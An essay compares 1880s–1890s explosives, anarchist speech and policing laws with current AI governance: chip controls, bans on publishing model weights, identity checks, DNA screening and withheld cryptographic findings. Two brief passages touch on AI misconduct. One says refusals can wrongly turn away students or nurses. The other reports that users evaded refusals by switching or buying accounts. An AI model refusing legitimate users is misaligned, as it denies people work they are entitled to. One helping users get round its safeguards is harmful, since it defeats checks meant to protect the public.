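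Germany adopted a fuller permit system in its law of 9 June 1884, after the Reichstag held all three readings on 13 and 15 May. *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossh. Baden* (Schlusser 1904), a handbook of regulations in the state of Baden, describes the system. Anyone who made, sold, imported or possessed explosives needed a police permit, which the authorities could withdraw. Makers and dealers had to keep a register. An applicant in Baden had to state the type of explosive, the largest amount he would hold at one time and where he would keep it. Someone who worked in several districts needed a permit from each.

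A person caught with explosives who could not prove that he had a permit faced between three months and two years in prison. This offence was easier to prove than the British one, since prosecutors did not have to show suspicious circumstances, but the sentence was much lighter. It also depended less on the judge's opinion of the accused, because the main question was whether he had a permit.

Austria followed with its own explosives law on 27 May 1885. Jensen groups it with the British, German and Belgian laws as a reaction to Fenians and Russian revolutionaries as well as anarchists. Belgium already had an explosives law from 1881, but its government introduced a stricter bill on 16 April 1886, and parliament passed it within a month. The bill, as it appears in the records of the Chambre des Représentants, the lower house, let the government require permits for making, storing, selling,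 transporting, using or possessing explosives. The government could withdraw any permit at any time, including those it had already granted.

The Belgian law lasted 70 years. It was still a legal basis for the country's explosives rules when the government proposed a replacement in *Projet de loi relatif aux substances et mélanges explosibles* (1955). The replacement passed in 1956 and was still a legal basis for Belgian regulations in 2015. Germany and Austria have also replaced their 1880s laws with other explosives acts.

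Switzerland's law of 12 April 1894 relied on punishment. The Federal Council, the national executive, promised relentless severity against anarchist agitation when it proposed the law, and expected heavy sentences to deter attacks. Parliament carried the offences over into a 1924 law that also covered poison gas, and they later became part of the criminal code.

In 2018 a man taped a firework rocket to a Swiss speed camera and lit it, causing about 11,200 francs of damage. Prosecutors wanted a conviction for endangering property with explosives, which carries at least a year in prison. Bundesgericht (2022), a ruling by the Swiss federal supreme court, rejected their appeal. For decades the court had read the offence broadly, as the legislators of 1894 and 1924 intended. It now observed that those legislators had been reacting to an anarchist danger that no longer seemed to exist in that form,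 and it limited the offence to explosions that endanger the public.

### The United States and the European Union

The United States had no general federal licence for explosives until it entered the First World War. The Federal Explosives Act of October 1917 required a licence to make, sell or possess them, but only in wartime. Congress revived the system for the Second World War. It introduced permanent federal licensing in the Organized Crime Control Act of 1970, after a series of bombings by radical groups. Manufacturers, importers and dealers needed licences, had to keep records and could not sell to convicted felons. Until Congress changed the law in 2002, people who bought and used explosives within one state often did not need a federal permit.

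The European Union now also regulates precursors, the ordinary chemicals from which people make explosives at home. A 2013 regulation restricted sales of some of these chemicals to the public but let each country choose between a ban, a licence and a simple register of buyers. A stricter regulation, which has applied since February 2021, ended the register option and requires shops and online marketplaces to report suspicious purchases. Businesses can still buy the chemicals, because farming and industry depend on them.

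### Leaks and results

The economy's need for explosives made the controls difficult to enforce. A Belgian parliamentary committee reported to the Chambre des Représentants in April 1886 that nobody seriously checked what miners did with the cartridges they received, and that some went to criminals. Someone had recently found a small box of dynamite cartridges buried in a mine worker's garden. One committee member thought mines used far too much dynamite and ordinary powder would do for everything except deepening a shaft. In France, Ravachol's group stole its dynamite from a quarry in 1892.

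Harcourt wanted British mine owners to lock up their dynamite and issue a day's supply at a time. The new certificates annoyed the industry. Joseph Cowen, the MP for Newcastle, suggested in May 1883 that sales of explosives had fallen by half in some mining districts. Harcourt answered that nearly all the complaints came from manufacturers rather than users.

A certificate for buying dynamite would not have stopped the Birmingham suspect, who had made his own nitroglycerine, so Harcourt extended the 1883 act to ingredients. But ingredients have so many innocent uses that a government cannot license everyone who buys them. Federal licensing of explosives had been in place for 25 years when Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols built the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, largely from farm fertiliser.

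National laws also differed, and British certificate rules did not apply to sellers in New York. The Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the Fenians had brought explosives in from abroad.

It is hard to tell whether licensing reduced attacks. Within weeks, Harcourt said the restrictions had done good, but he offered no figures on crime. The Fenians bombed Parliament and the Tower of London in 1885, 21 months after the 1883 act, although their campaign ended that year. Belgium had anarchist bombings in the 1890s despite its permits. Jensen thinks Britain's explosives laws and its new political police, the Special Branch, helped it deal with anarchists in that decade. But he also credits stable institutions and strong trade unions, and doesn't separate the effect of the explosives laws from that of the other factors.

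At best, these laws made dynamite harder to get and gave police a reason to arrest someone with a store of it before he used it. They could not stop the assassins from using daggers and pistols.

### Chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controlling AI the way governments control materials for weapons of mass destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call this approach nonproliferation and aim it at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that rival great powers could cooperate on it because none of them gains if terrorists acquire such weapons. For the same reason, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet Union collapsed.

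*Superintelligence Strategy* identifies advanced chips as the first bottleneck. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, and concludes that export controls on chips would substantially limit what rogue actors can do. It proposes that sellers obtain a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and that they report resales. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips themselves could report their approximate location, need regular authorisation to keep working, and shut down if moved to a forbidden country.

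Chips suit this kind of control better than dynamite did because few factories can make them, they are expensive, and they could be made to report their location. The United States already uses the manufacturing bottleneck against China, and has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips there since October 2022. In December 2025, however, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but not top-of-the-line chip. Export licences fall well short of the worldwide register that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

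Even a perfect register would do little to stop a terrorist group from using a model that someone else had trained. The cited correlation concerns the computing power needed to train a model. Running a trained model takes much less, and a small group was never likely to train its own. Chip controls would help mainly by reducing the number of companies able to train a dangerous model and then publish it or lose it to thieves.

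### Published models

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because nobody can undo a release. They propose an international agreement not to publish the weights, or trained parameters, of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They would also have companies vet their staff and limit access to the weights. These measures are meant to keep the weights from terrorists and ideological insiders, and they accept that a determined superpower could probably still get them. They argue that trying to stop a superpower would mean driving out the many Chinese researchers American companies depend on.

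Neither American federal law nor the European Union's AI Act contains a general ban on publishing powerful models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

A ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer. In the 1880s, bombers could get explosives from a neighbouring country with weak laws, but they had to smuggle every case across the border, whereas a company that publishes a model makes it available everywhere at once. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of biological attack would persuade rival states to agree to a ban, as it did with the Biological Weapons Convention. These states would also need to agree on a test for when a model has reached the limit, and to apply it before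 release.

Britain's NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Chip licences and customer checks cannot stop someone who has already downloaded a model. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models could still give defenders time to prepare while the best models remained closed. How much time they would have depends on how quickly open models catch up.

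### Hosted models and resold access

For hosted models, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter both questions and answers, and test these safeguards with government experts who have access to classified knowledge about weapons. They report that some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded.

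They also recommend "know your customer" checks like those banks make. A virologist with a legitimate need could prove who they were and get fuller answers, and the company could bar anyone who tried to misuse the model. In the United States such checks are largely company policy. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for government identification before giving them access to its most advanced models. Companies also use staged release, in which a few vetted users, often people who defend computer systems, get a new model before the public does.

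The obvious way around an identity check is to buy access from someone who has passed it. Boko Haram's trained users got around refusals by switching accounts, and a blocked customer loses little if they can buy another login. Harcourt's certificates had the same weakness, since a respectable holder could pass dynamite on.

Some safeguards still work when accounts are resold. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons works whoever is asking, and a provider can look for accounts with suspicious patterns of use. Reselling accounts with fewer restrictions is more dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could lift some safeguards for business customers while keeping them for new anonymous accounts. Those business accounts would be worth much more to a reseller, so the provider would have to keep monitoring their use after checking the customer's identity.

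### DNA synthesis

Access to synthetic DNA can be controlled through the companies that make it to order, more as it was in the old explosives trade. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet and receives physical DNA. Before making it, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This screening works whether the customer got help from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook, so it is one of the few controls that remain effective after models are published.

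Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium. The United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to federal funding. Under a White House framework of April 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned biotechnology law.

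DNA screening has weaknesses familiar from explosives controls. Where screening is voluntary or rules differ between countries, a customer can look for a supplier that does not check. Benchtop machines let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories, much as people can make explosives at home, so the 2024 American framework covered the companies that sell these machines. A list of known pathogens is also less useful against a sequence that nobody has seen before. But unlike most ingredients of explosives, the DNA of a dangerous virus has few innocent buyers, so suppliers can refuse to sell it without disrupting much legitimate research.

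### Licensing the developers

Laws on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, so far rely more on disclosure than on permits. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law that December. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. None of these laws requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

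The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that resembles the revocable permits of the 1880s. Such an order would work on a hosted model, but not on copies of an open model.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed stronger American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block training that it judged too risky. Since a government cannot recall a published model, this power would let it act while there was still only one copy to control. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

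David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. Anthropic could gain this way, and a regulator that relied on the leading companies for technical advice might come to share their view of what is dangerous.

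Explosives regulation also affected competition. In 1883 a firm of gunpowder manufacturers sent a circular noting that the strict new rules on dynamite did not apply to other explosives. Harcourt took it as a complaint, but it may equally have been an advertisement. A firm's interest in a rule does not make the rule unnecessary. The manager of a New York dynamite company who called for a law in 1903 might also have gained from one, but he was right that anyone could walk in and buy a case.

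Lawmakers could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the few companies that train the largest models and by having independent officials decide what to block. These measures would not answer the objection that an American law cannot stop a developer in another country from training and publishing a similar model.

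## Restricting instructions, advocacy and membership

In the 1880s and 1890s governments began to punish people whom explosives laws did not cover because they never handled explosives, such as editors who praised bombers, people who wrote bomb manuals and people who only went to meetings. Laws less directly connected to an explosion relied more on guesses about whether words or friendships would lead to violence. Governments and AI companies now make similar guesses when they decide which questions a model should refuse and which discoveries should stay secret.

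### The French laws of 1893 and 1894

France's press law of 1881 was among the most liberal in Europe. Prosecutors could charge a writer who directly urged murder, looting or arson, but a jury heard the case, and police could not normally arrest the writer or seize his papers before trial.

Vaillant threw his bomb into the Chamber of Deputies on Saturday 9 December 1893. On Monday the government introduced amendments to the press law, and the deputies passed them the same day. The new law, dated 12 December, made it a crime to praise murder, theft, arson or bombing, even if the writer urged nobody to act. It raised the maximum sentence for incitement from two years to five and allowed arrest and seizure before trial.

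A law of 18 December dealt with membership. The penal code already punished criminal gangs, but its wording suited organised bands of robbers. The new version covered any association, whatever its size or duration, and any *entente*, or understanding, formed to prepare or commit crimes against people or property. Members could get up to 20 years of forced labour even if no crime followed. People who knowingly gave them lodging or a meeting place could also go to prison, but a member who informed on the others before any prosecution escaped punishment. A law against formal organisations would have missed most anarchists, who had few of them, but "understanding" was so vague a term that prosecutors could try to find one in an exchange of letters.

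On 1 January 1894 police raided 552 homes, and over the whole campaign they held 284 people without trial. In February a court sentenced Jean Grave, editor of the anarchist paper *La Révolte*, to two years in prison for a book of anarchist theory. The main anarchist papers had closed by the end of March. The attacks continued, from the Café Terminus bombing in February to President Carnot's murder in June.

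Parliament responded to Carnot's murder with a law of 28 July 1894 aimed at anarchists by name, though it did not define anarchism. It had six articles:

- Professional judges, not juries, would try incitement and praise of crime when the purpose was anarchist propaganda.
- Private incitement became an offence, with a sentence of three months to two years. It could consist of a remark to an acquaintance, but a court could not convict on the listener's word alone.
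- Judges could send some repeat offenders to a penal colony for life after their prison term.
- Prisoners would serve their sentences in solitary confinement.
- Courts could ban newspapers from reporting all or part of a trial if they thought the reports might endanger public order.
- Judges could still reduce a sentence for mitigating circumstances.

The reporting ban was a response to the publicity that defendants such as Henry had gained from their courtroom speeches. During the debate, the socialist deputy Jean Jaurès proposed that politicians who took bribes should also count as having incited anarchist propaganda, arguing that corruption made people despise the state. The Chamber rejected the amendment.

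Critics called the three laws the *lois scélérates*, or "villainous laws". The best-known denunciation of them was the 1899 pamphlet *Les Lois scélérates de 1893-1894*, by Francis de Pressensé, "Un Juriste" and Pouget. "Un Juriste" was the young Léon Blum, later prime minister. De Pressensé placed the laws in a series of French panics in which reactionaries had exploited an attack and liberty had been sacrificed for a false sense of security.

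The July 1894 law outlasted the anarchist attacks by almost a century. Parliament repealed it only in December 1992, while preparing for a new penal code (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'entrée en vigueur du nouveau code pénal*, 1992). The ideas behind the December 1893 laws remain in French law, which still punishes people for praising terrorism and for joining a criminal association that has not yet committed a crime.

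### The Trial of the Thirty

In August 1894, the government prosecuted thirty people in Paris for criminal association. The defendants included writers such as Grave and Sébastien Faure, the art critic Félix Fénéon, and a gang of burglars around Léon Ortiz, who stole in the name of anarchism. By trying them together, the government tried to prove that the theorists and the thieves belonged to the same anarchist conspiracy.

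The court used its new power to keep the questioning of Grave and Faure out of the newspapers. Reporters could still print other exchanges, including Fénéon's replies to the judge. When the judge said that a witness had seen him talking to an anarchist behind a lamppost, Fénéon asked which side of a lamppost was its behind.

The jury convicted only Ortiz and two associates, and only of ordinary crimes. Ortiz got 15 years of forced labour. The jury acquitted all the writers because the prosecution had not shown that they had agreed on anything with the burglars. In October the court, sitting without a jury, sentenced five absent defendants, including Émile Pouget, to 20 years. An amnesty early in 1895 allowed Pouget to return.

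Criminal association was serious enough to require a jury trial, and the jurors looked for evidence of an actual agreement. The July law had ended jury trials for people accused only of anarchist speech.

### A murder charge based on speech

Johann Most, a German anarchist, spent over a year in a British prison for celebrating the murder of Alexander II in his newspaper. He then moved to New York, where in 1885 he published a manual on explosives and other weapons. No American law banned the manual, and nobody prosecuted him for publishing it.

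Prosecutors used the manual against other people at the Haymarket trial of 1886, where they introduced it as evidence of what the eight defendants wanted. The defendants' newspapers had carried extracts, and witnesses had seen it on sale at anarchist picnics.

With the bomber unidentified, Illinois charged all eight with murder as accomplices, though most were not there when the bomb went off. Judge Joseph Gary told the jury it could convict if the defendants had publicly advised murder, even if they named no time, place or victim, and someone had committed murder because of that advice. The jury did not need to know who that person was.

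The weak point was the claim of causation, because a court can hardly decide that a speech moved a man to murder without knowing who he was or whether he had heard it. The Illinois Supreme Court still upheld the convictions in 1887. Four of the men were hanged that November, and a fifth killed himself in his cell before the hangings.

In June 1893 Governor John Peter Altgeld pardoned the three surviving defendants. He published a long attack on the trial instead of simply saying that the men had suffered enough. He argued that a bailiff had picked a hostile jury, that the judge was biased, and that the state had never connected the bomber to the defendants' words. He thought the bomber might have been taking revenge for police brutality. Newspapers denounced Altgeld as an anarchist, and he lost his bid for re-election in 1896.

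Most historians have agreed with Altgeld about the trial. But Timothy Messer-Kruse, who went back to the trial record, argues that there was real evidence of a bomb plot involving some of the defendants, especially Louis Lingg, who had made bombs. If he is right, Illinois could have tried those men for their part in the plot, but the judge's instruction also allowed the jury to convict the others for what they wrote and said.

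### Criminal anarchy, from New York to *Brandenburg*

New York punished Most again under existing law. The day before Czolgosz shot McKinley in September 1901, Most's paper had reprinted a roughly fifty-year-old essay about killing tyrants, and a court jailed him for a year for breaching the peace. But legislators wanted a broader offence, and in April 1902 New York made it a crime to advocate "criminal anarchy", the doctrine that people should overthrow organised government by force, assassination or other unlawful means.

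The law covered speakers, publishers, and anyone who joined or helped organise a group that taught the doctrine, and it carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Other states passed similar laws, and in 1903 Congress barred anarchists from immigrating.

New York hardly used its law until the Red Scare of 1919, and then mainly against communists. Benjamin Gitlow, a socialist, received a sentence of five to ten years for helping to publish a manifesto that called for mass strikes and a revolutionary dictatorship. There was no evidence that the manifesto had any effect. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by seven votes to two in *Gitlow v. New York* (1925).

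The majority assumed that the Constitution's protection of free speech applied to state governments, which later made *Gitlow* important to civil liberties lawyers. But it held that a state could ban a whole class of speech that tended to endanger the state, without waiting for unrest to break out. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting, replied that "every idea is an incitement". He would have asked whether this manifesto created a clear and present danger, and thought it plainly did not. Governor Al Smith pardoned Gitlow that December.

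The court took more than forty years to abandon this approach. In *Whitney v. California* (1927) it upheld a woman's conviction for helping to organise a communist party, although she had opposed its revolutionary programme. In 1951 it upheld the convictions of the Communist Party's leaders. It began to narrow the law in *Yates v. United States* (1957), when it distinguished teaching a doctrine from urging people to act. In *Scales v. United States* (1961) it allowed punishment for membership only if the member was active, knew of the group's illegal aims and intended to further them.

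In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally of possible "revengeance" against the government. It also overruled *Whitney*. Since then, American governments have been able to punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

The Haymarket instruction would fail this test, because general advice to commit murder at no particular time is not incitement to imminent action. Most of the July 1894 law would fail it too. Under the test, a propagandist who persuades a stranger to attack in six months' time has probably committed no crime, which worries prosecutors.

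### Teaching people to make bombs

*Brandenburg* covers persuasion, but a bomb manual can be dangerous without persuading anyone. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked the Justice Department to study bomb-making information. The department reported in 1997 that this information was easy to find in books and online, and that some bombers had used it. In 1999 Congress made it a federal crime to teach or distribute such information while intending that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or knowing that a particular person plans to. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

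This law does not cover chemistry teachers, encyclopedias, or an author who sells a manual to everyone and can say he never knew what any buyer intended. Prosecutors have used it sparingly, sometimes against political activists. Sherman Austin, a young anarchist who ran a website carrying bomb-making instructions, pleaded guilty and got a year in prison in 2003. Prosecutors also charged Rodney Coronado, a convicted animal-rights arsonist, after he answered a question at a public talk by explaining how he had made a firebomb. A jury could not agree on whether he intended anyone to copy him, and he later pleaded guilty.

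In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training for designated foreign terrorist groups, even training in how to settle disputes peacefully. The court reasoned that any help could free a group's resources for violence. Britain punishes possession of information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. In 2017 a jury acquitted Josh Walker, who had fought against the Islamic State in Syria, of possessing part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 manual. He had printed it for a student role-playing exercise. Like a defendant under the suspicious-possession clause of the Explosive Substances Act, he had to explain to a jury why he had it.

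### Manuals, martyrs and the number of bombs

There is some reason to think militant writing mattered. Crossland's *No one is safe* attributes the French attacks of the 1890s partly to how Most and others promoted dynamite, and notes that unemployed young men read the radical magazines widely. But this is mostly evidence about persuasion, and it does not show that the attackers learned their techniques from a manual.

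Nobody has shown that suppressing manuals reduced bombings. Most's book circulated freely in the United States, which had few anarchist bombings in the following decade. Military and chemical handbooks contained much of the same information. In *The Wrong Hands* (2015), the historian Ann Larabee follows such manuals from Most to the internet and shows how often prosecutors have cited a dissenter's possession of one as evidence of a dangerous character, whether or not he had used it.

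France offers a slightly better test of the wider restrictions on speech. The two December laws closed newspapers but did not prevent the killing of Carnot. Attacks in France largely stopped after the harsher July law, but silencing writers may not be the reason. By the end of 1895 Grave, Faure and Pouget, whom the law was meant to silence, were all publishing newspapers again, and the bombings did not resume.

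The evidence that trials made martyrs is stronger. Emma Goldman, later the best-known anarchist in the United States, said her commitment to the movement began with the Haymarket hangings. The French attackers also cited executions as a motive, though the state had executed Ravachol and Vaillant for their crimes, not their opinions. The Trial of the Thirty made no martyrs. It led to jokes and acquittals, and no writers were executed. A conviction seems most useful to a movement when the sentence is irreversible and the evidence is weak, as in Chicago.

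A workable law cannot depend on the words alone. Most's manual mixed technical directions with calls for revolution, and a reader might want only one of the two. Banning the subject matter would also restrict chemists, while a ban on the politics would apply to Grave. Under the American law of 1999, guilt depends on what the teacher intended or knew about a particular pupil, which is hard to prove but at least concerns a step toward a specific crime.

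### Models that refuse, and weights as speech

An AI company usually cannot tell what a user intends, so it trains its models to refuse requests based on their subject and context. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it planned to release the model widely but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

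An AI company can refuse far more requests than a legislature could forbid, because a refusal sends nobody to prison. It can also refuse a student, a novelist or a nurse for no good reason, and the user cannot appeal to a court. The First Amendment restricts the government and generally does not stop a private company from refusing to answer. If a government ordered the refusals, courts would have to decide whether the order restricted speech.

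Publishing model weights raises a similar question. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the United States once treated as a munition. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it without clear standards, deadlines and court review. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, which ended without a final ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code was protected, but noted that the government had more room to regulate it because of what it does when it runs.

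Model weights fit these precedents awkwardly. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights, but researchers do publish them for colleagues to study and build on. A court might well protect publication to some degree and still allow a narrow ban on models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons. The 1999 bomb-making law would seldom apply to developers, because they publish to everyone and know nothing about any particular user.

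Governments have also tried to limit publication of research. In 1979 the United States obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on hydrogen bomb design. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. In 2011 a federal advisory board asked two scientific journals to leave out the methods from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. One obstacle to withholding the methods was that no system existed for sharing them only with the scientists who needed them.

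### The withheld cryptographic findings

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing attacks on cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check them. The HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it worked. The AES result was a subtler speed-up, and an expert would have to confirm that even a machine-checked proof of it proved the right thing.

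Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies kept them secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work. All three did, according to Reuters' sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), with Anthropic pausing from October and Google from November.

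The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices did not specify which cryptography, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop such attacks.

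The case for withholding the methods is much stronger than the case for suppressing Most's manual. Few people could have worked out these attacks for themselves, and the systems at risk need time to switch to new encryption. Publishing a working method before then would help attackers more than anyone else.

But secrecy caused problems within days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected, while a former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Others tried to deduce which algorithm was weak from the wording of the NSA's advice. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, an independent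 security expert, collects these guesses and fears that they will push organisations into hasty upgrades that break important systems. As he understands it, the people who know the facts have had to promise secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

The pause in research is harder to defend than the secrecy about methods. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." A Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. In their joint statement, the two companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. According to VandeHei, some American officials fear that China could steal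 the companies' work. That is a reasonable answer to part of this criticism, because research that nobody has done cannot be stolen.

### Who decides, and who can appeal

So far the AI companies and the NSA have decided between them what to withhold, without publishing any rules. According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has now shown the companies proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The government could classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and bar them from seeing it.

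Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" because encryption matters so much to national security. The NSA has the expertise to make these decisions, but it also has a conflict of interest, since an encryption weakness that endangers American banks may help the agency read foreign messages.

The United States weighs that conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies discuss whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying. Soghoian considers the process tilted toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process needs to change because AI will uncover many more flaws.

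The government's influence goes beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. The known agreement between the government and AI companies is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

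Gitlow lost his case, but he knew the charge and contested it in open court, and later judges took up the dissent. *The Progressive* could fight the order against it before a judge. A company that pauses at the NSA's request has no order to challenge, and it may not want to challenge the request if it depends on the government's goodwill. A researcher whose paper goes unpublished has even less standing to object, and a bank customer whose data may be at risk has none.

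A more open arrangement has a precedent. In 1981, after several clashes between the NSA and academic cryptographers, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could suggest changes, and an author who disagreed could publish anyway. Voluntary review would be too weak for a working attack on encryption that banks still use. But a formal rule could give the author written reasons, a deadline and a hearing before a judge with access to the secret evidence. It could also require the government to justify continued secrecy once the vulnerable systems are no longer in use. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods.

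## Surveillance, identification and informers

Laws on explosives and speech were of little use to police who did not know whom to watch. France, Austria and Russia had spied on political suspects for decades before dynamite, while many Britons were proud that their country had no political police. By 1914 Britain had a permanent political police force, and Russia and Italy had agents in many foreign cities. Companies that run chatbots can now examine the conversations of far more people than those forces ever watched, and have to decide when to call the police.

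### Permanent political police

London's Metropolitan Police set up a Special Irish Branch in March 1883 to hunt the Fenian bombers. The bombings stopped in 1885, but the unit stayed, dropped "Irish" from its name and began to watch anarchists and foreign refugees. Jensen credits the Special Branch with preventing several anarchist bombings in the 1890s, and no anarchist attacked a British or foreign ruler on British soil. The branch later watched suffragettes, communists and anti-apartheid campaigners. In 2006 the police merged it into a counter-terrorism command.

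Russia ran its foreign police from Paris, where many of its revolutionaries lived in exile. The office opened in 1883 and closed after the revolution of 1917.

Italy built its network abroad later. In the nineteenth century its consulates sometimes hired informers, but only one Italian policeman worked abroad to coordinate them, in Paris from 1882. In October 1900, three months after Bresci shot King Umberto, Italy sent policemen to New York and Buenos Aires to recruit informers among Italian emigrants. It sent others to Brazil and London in 1901, and six to Egypt in 1902. By 1907 Italy had a police commissioner in Vermont to watch Luigi Galleani, who was editing an anarchist paper near the granite quarries where many Italians worked. Jensen thinks only Russia had a larger network.

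The Italian agents knew things that local police did not. Paterson, New Jersey, where Bresci had lived, was one of the largest anarchist centres in the United States. After Umberto's murder, its police chief, who spoke no Italian, told journalists that the town had no anarchists.

*Founded on Fear* (Klem, 2020) describes how other governments across Europe set up permanent central bureaus at home for anarchist intelligence after the murder of Empress Elisabeth in 1898. The bureaus were meant to fight a worldwide conspiracy that did not exist, but they were still useful for tracking individuals.

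### Bertillon's measurements

Before the First World War, most countries other than Russia did not require passports, and a man could give a new name each time police arrested him. A photograph helped police identify him only if a clerk could find it among tens of thousands of others.

Alphonse Bertillon, a clerk at the Paris police headquarters, solved this filing problem in the early 1880s. He relied on two facts: adult bones hardly change in length, and two people seldom match on many measurements at once. His system, called anthropometry or Bertillonage, worked as follows:

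1. A trained officer measured the prisoner with calipers and rulers. The standard set had eleven measurements, including height, arm span, the length and breadth of the head, and the length of the left foot, forearm and middle finger.
2. A clerk wrote the figures on a card, added photographs from the front and side, and noted eye colour, scars and tattoos.
3. The clerk classed the main measurements as small, medium or large, and filed the card in the drawer for that combination.
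4. When police next arrested the man, they measured him again, went to the same drawer and compared the few cards in it with the prisoner.

Suppose a bureau had 90,000 cards and each measurement divided them into three equal groups. Head length would reduce the search to 30,000 cards and head breadth to 10,000. After six measurements about 123 cards would remain, which a clerk could then narrow down by eye colour and scars. In 1892 Bertillon measured Ravachol and matched him to the record of François Koenigstein, a man wanted for murder.

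Police could not measure a suspect who was still at large, so they used the *portrait parlé*, or "spoken portrait", a standard verbal description of the face and body. The observer chose a set term for each of about a dozen fixed features, such as the slope of the forehead and the shape of the ear. A photograph had to go by post, but police could telegraph these terms to every port and frontier station. In 1907 the criminologist Rodolphe Reiss published a code that shortened the terms further.

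Jean Viguié, the head of the French Sûreté, or detective police, promoted the method at the Rome conference of 1898, and the conference encouraged other countries to adopt it. He said it would be "like a universal eye staring at noted criminals" whatever disguise they wore. Officers learned to use it in thirty lessons of two hours each.

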